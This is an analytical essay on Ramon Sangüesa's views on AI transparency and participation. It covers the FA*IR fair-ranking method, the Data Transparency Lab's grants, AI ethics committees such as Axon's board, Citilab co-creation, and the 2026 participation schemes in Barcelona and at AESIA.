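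The ruling supports Sangüesa's view that access to code is essential. Civio needed seven years to win that access, which suggests that he passed over the issue too quickly. He also worried that ordinary people wouldn't understand code, but one organisation with good programmers can check BOSCO on behalf of every household that applies.

BOSCO is an easier case than the ones that troubled him most, because it applies criteria written into government regulations and nobody has to work out what a network has learned. For the same reason, it may not count as AI under the AI Act, in which case Article 86 wouldn't help a household denied the discount. Civio can check the legal side of the justification by comparing the code with the regulations, but reading the code won't answer the political question of whether those regulations give the discount to the right people.

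## What does he ask of developers and public institutions?

Sangüesa gives few direct instructions. At the end of the *BiD* essay, he writes that the demand for transparency should enter public debate, and that the debate should involve every group the systems affect. He reports that researchers are trying to build fairness into software, that professional associations now describe ethical design practices, and that AI ethics committees are spreading. He sees some promise in all three but doesn't tell anyone to adopt them. His firmest advice to developers, to work in multidisciplinary teams, comes from the 2019 essay he wrote with Guersenzvaig.

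### Writing fairness into software

The essay names three initiatives that were looking for technical methods to make systems fair and to let people trace how a result came about: the Data Transparency Lab; FATML, a research community on fairness in machine learning; and DAT, a 2016 workshop in New York.

Sangüesa doesn't describe any of the methods. One that the Data Transparency Lab paid for is FA\*IR, a program that reorders search results. Suppose a recruiter searches a jobs site for programmers. Half the qualified candidates are women, but the four with the highest scores are men. If gender made no difference to the order, each place would be like a coin toss, and four men in a row would have a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The site's engineer has told the program not to accept anything less likely than 10%. It leaves the first three men where they are, since a run of three has a probability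 of 12.5%, and moves the highest-scoring woman up to fourth place. Further down, it requires at least two women in the first seven places and three in the first nine. (The real program also corrects for testing so many places.)

Telefónica (2017) announced a €50,000 grant for the project, which involved teams from Germany, Italy and Spain. *FairSearch* (2019) presents the resulting free package for search engines, which includes a method for training a ranking model to be fair from the start.

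The engineer still has to choose the numbers. The recruiter's company might object that women make up only 30% of qualified candidates. With that figure, the program would require one woman in the first ten places instead of three. The program can apply either figure, but it can't determine which is right or make the recruiter phone the women on the list.

This is close to Sangüesa's own explanation of why many technical initiatives fail. He thinks part of the solution lies outside the data and algorithms, in the social and political practices around a system. He doesn't name a failed initiative, so his claim that many fail is hard to check, but the Pittsburgh child welfare model fits his explanation because better code wouldn't change how officials decide to remove children. He complains that the main centres of AI development were slow to look beyond their technical work. He prefers frameworks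 in which several disciplines work out the ethical and legal rules before software implements them.

### The Data Transparency Lab

Sangüesa knew this kind of work firsthand because he was coordinating the Data Transparency Lab in 2015. Nikolaos Laoutaris, a computer scientist then at the Spanish phone company Telefónica, co-founded the lab in 2014, according to IMDEA Networks' *Nikolaos Laoutaris*. Its founding members were Telefónica, Mozilla, MIT and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. Alonso, in *Telefónica I+D champions the Data Transparency Lab*, also lists a centre at the University of Surrey.

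One early tool, Sheriff, checked whether online shops changed their prices according to a visitor's IP address, which shows roughly where the visitor is. A customer in Spain sees only one price and can't know that somebody in Argentina is paying less. Telefónica's researchers developed the tool with UPC and Carlos III University.

Most of the Data Transparency Lab's known work was grants. In 2015 it received more than 60 applications and gave six projects €50,000 each, according to Blogthinkbig's *300,000 euro funding, 6 projects* (2015). A Princeton team planned to check a million websites for hidden tracking every month. Researchers in Madrid proposed a tool to show Facebook users, in real time, how much value their activity generated for the company. By November 2017 the lab had invested over a million euros in three years, according to Telefónica's *The Data Transparency Lab strengthens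 its work on data transparency* (2017).

Most of these tools deal with which data companies use and who uses them, the first part of Sangüesa's definition of transparency. They would have been little help to Núria, the nurse in the loan example, who already knew what data the bank had on her and wanted to know why it had refused her.

The lab also had a narrow leadership. Specialists assessed the 2015 applications, and a board with one member from each of the four founders made the final choice. Telefónica and AT&T, which had joined by 2017, hold a lot of data about their customers. None of the twelve projects chosen in 2015 and 2017 set out to examine what phone companies do with such data, though perhaps nobody proposed one. Sangüesa's part in these choices is unclear, but he was neither on the 2015 board nor a chair of the committee that assessed the applications.

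It is also unclear how the lab ended. Its last known awards are from November 2018, when Telefónica (2018) named three winners, including a fact-checking app and a project to expose how Facebook's algorithms work. Sangüesa's 2019 biography lists the coordinator's job as a past position. Laoutaris now directs a Data Transparency Group at a research institute in Madrid.

### Design practice and other disciplines

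On design practices that include ethics, Sangüesa cites *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of voluntary recommendations from the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. He takes it as a sign of "a certain amount of progression" but doesn't discuss its contents. In 2021 the IEEE published a related voluntary standard, IEEE 7000. Developers who follow it identify the people a system may affect, ask which values are at stake, rank those values, and turn them into requirements that engineers can check. The company building the system runs the process.

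In their essay, Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig argue that all design contains norms. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a spoon roughly determines how much food goes into a mouth. Designers therefore influence how people behave, even if they can't fully determine how people will use a product. Determining use is harder still when the product keeps learning after its release. They conclude that designers need to be aware of their ethical task and prepared for it.

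They also found that designers and data scientists judge a system differently. A data scientist might test how often a phone puts the right pictures in an album of dogs. A designer would also want to know whether the owner likes having an album created automatically. Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on the other, and they saw no reliable way to translate between the two. They thought the only way forward for now was to put designers and data scientists on the same team. They also wanted ethical expertise and a clear sense of responsibility.

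This is sensible advice, but it barely covers who has the authority to decide. Even when a team includes an ethicist, its manager can still release a product she objected to.

In the essay, Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig also call more sustainable hardware "an ethical imperative". In support, they write that training common large models emits almost five times as much carbon as an average American car, fuel included. This is an overstatement, because the figure is an estimate for an unusually energy-intensive procedure in which a program tries out thousands of designs for a model. Training one ordinary model of the time emitted far less.

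### Ethics committees

Sangüesa compares AI ethics committees with bioethics only briefly, and he introduces the idea with "perhaps". An important difference is that medical committees often have legal power. In Spain, a clinical trial can't start without a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee. AI companies usually set up their own committees, choose the members and treat their opinions as advice. A company can then point to its committee when critics complain, whether or not it followed their advice.

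Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, shows what can happen when an ethics committee disagrees with its company. In 2022 a majority of Axon's AI ethics board advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the company announced plans for such drones anyway. Within days it had paused the project, and nine board members had resigned. The board couldn't stop the announcement, but its members were independent enough to leave and say why in public, and a committee without that independence would be much less useful.

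The *BiD* essay doesn't say who should appoint an ethics committee or what should happen if the committee says no. Sangüesa had asked such questions years earlier about other institutions, including one he helped found.

### Citilab and co-creation

In *La tecnocultura y su democratización*, the Spanish version of his Catalan article on labs, Sangüesa (2013) compares how much say different kinds of lab give citizens. He uses the "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban planning, published in 1969. It has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Consultation is only the fourth, because officials can listen to citizens and then do what they had already planned.

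Citilab opened in 2007 in a former textile factory in Cornellà, just outside Barcelona. One of its projects, SporTic, began with the teenagers of a football team. The players learned to film, choose which pictures to show and get them online, and they ended up broadcasting their own matches live on the web. In another project, SenseTinta, people who knew nothing about digital technology designed an online magazine.

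Sangüesa thought these projects gave people real skills but no influence over Citilab itself. Management chose the projects in private, and citizens had no say or vote in how the money was spent. The centre planned one year at a time, largely around the grants available from the Spanish government and the European Union. He preferred Medialab Prado in Madrid, which put out open calls for projects and shared their leadership with outside collaborators. Sangüesa had directed innovation at Citilab until 2010, which gives his criticism some weight but also means he isn't a neutral witness.

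He was harsher about "living labs", where companies and public bodies test products with users. Citing other researchers, he wrote that the European network of labs had no body to represent citizens, and that people mostly supplied ideas and feedback for a process that others led. Critics now make the same objection to AI consultations.

In CCCB Lab's *Co-Creation in Culture* (February 2014), Sangüesa recalls asking his first co-creation students what the term meant. They suggested a supermarket offer that packaged a bottle of gin with a bottle of tonic. He meant people making something together without knowing beforehand what it would be, and learning from one another as they went.

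In Kukuxumusu Relocated, the whole company Kukuxumusu moved into an art gallery, where the staff did their everyday jobs as part of an artwork. The move was meant to get them to reflect on their work, as a first step towards redesigning the company together. Sangüesa reports that they learned a great deal about how they worked, but doesn't say whether anything changed when they went back, or whether the staff could have insisted on changes.

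He acknowledges that the method has limits. Outsiders are very useful when a group is looking for ideas, but they can slow down production unless they learn the necessary skills. Experts therefore rank higher when the group makes decisions.

### Who takes part, and who decides

That hierarchy is a problem for the public debate he called for in 2018. In the article on labs, he took as a model open-source software, where programmers earn a say by showing what they can do. He admitted this was a very hard requirement and wanted to help more people meet it. That requirement may suit a volunteer project, but Omega Young, who lost her Medicaid in Indiana while in hospital, had a claim to be heard whether or not she could program. The 2018 essay is better because it asks for the participation of everyone affected and treats their difficulty in understanding the technology as something to overcome.

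It doesn't say how to find them. An open meeting about Indiana's system would have attracted campaigners and people with free evenings, but probably few hospital patients. Organisers could instead choose people at random, as Belgium did in 2024, when 60 people discussed AI over three weekends. But a random sample may include hardly anyone on welfare, so the organisers would also have to invite some applicants.

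According to his 2013 article, the more people take part in a lab's decisions, the more democratic the lab is. By that standard, a debate is only a beginning. The 2018 essay doesn't specify whether participants should be able to change or stop a system.

He says even less about disagreement. The co-creation text mentions that a group in an open-source project can "fork" the code, which means copying it and continuing separately. People who disagree about a public welfare system don't have that option, so somebody has to decide for everyone, and those who lose the argument need a way to appeal.

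### Barcelona and AESIA in 2026

Two Spanish institutions have since tried to organise participation in AI policy. There is no evidence that Sangüesa influenced either, but they are useful for comparison.

The Ajuntament de Barcelona's current plan, titled *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial*, dates from 2026, runs to 2028 and has 21 objectives. They include guaranteeing citizen participation as the city council and the city introduce AI, and promoting democratically responsible decisions. The plan builds on a 2021 strategy that created an independent advisory council on AI, ethics and digital rights. The advisory council assesses the effects of an algorithmic system before the city starts using it, much as a medical committee reviews a trial before it begins. Unlike a medical committee's refusal, however, its advice isn't binding.

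Barcelona has also worked with other European cities on a common format for a register of algorithms. Residents should be able to look up the data used to train a system, its legal basis and how people supervise it. That would cover much of what Sangüesa means by transparency, though a resident can't learn from a general entry why the system turned her down. The city also has a protocol for applying ethical standards and data protection when it buys and runs these systems. This is close to the combination of law, ethics and technology that he favoured.

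AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has set up an Ideas Lab to study the effects of AI and propose policies. AESIA's *The Laboratory* describes an advisory committee with members from universities, business, the public sector and "social agents", a term that in Spain usually means trade unions and employers' associations. The committee identifies problems for working groups of experts to study. The lab also collects concerns from citizens and associations at participatory meetings, to add to the experts' proposals. It produces reports and recommendations.

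AESIA had already proposed four opening themes: women, disinformation, minors and the labour market. Work on the first two was due to start when the committee was formed on 9 April 2026. AESIA quotes a government strategy that promises "co-creation of AI governance", but on Arnstein's ladder the meetings look more like consultation, because citizens can raise concerns but the experts decide what to do with them. AESIA doesn't say what happens if citizens and experts disagree.
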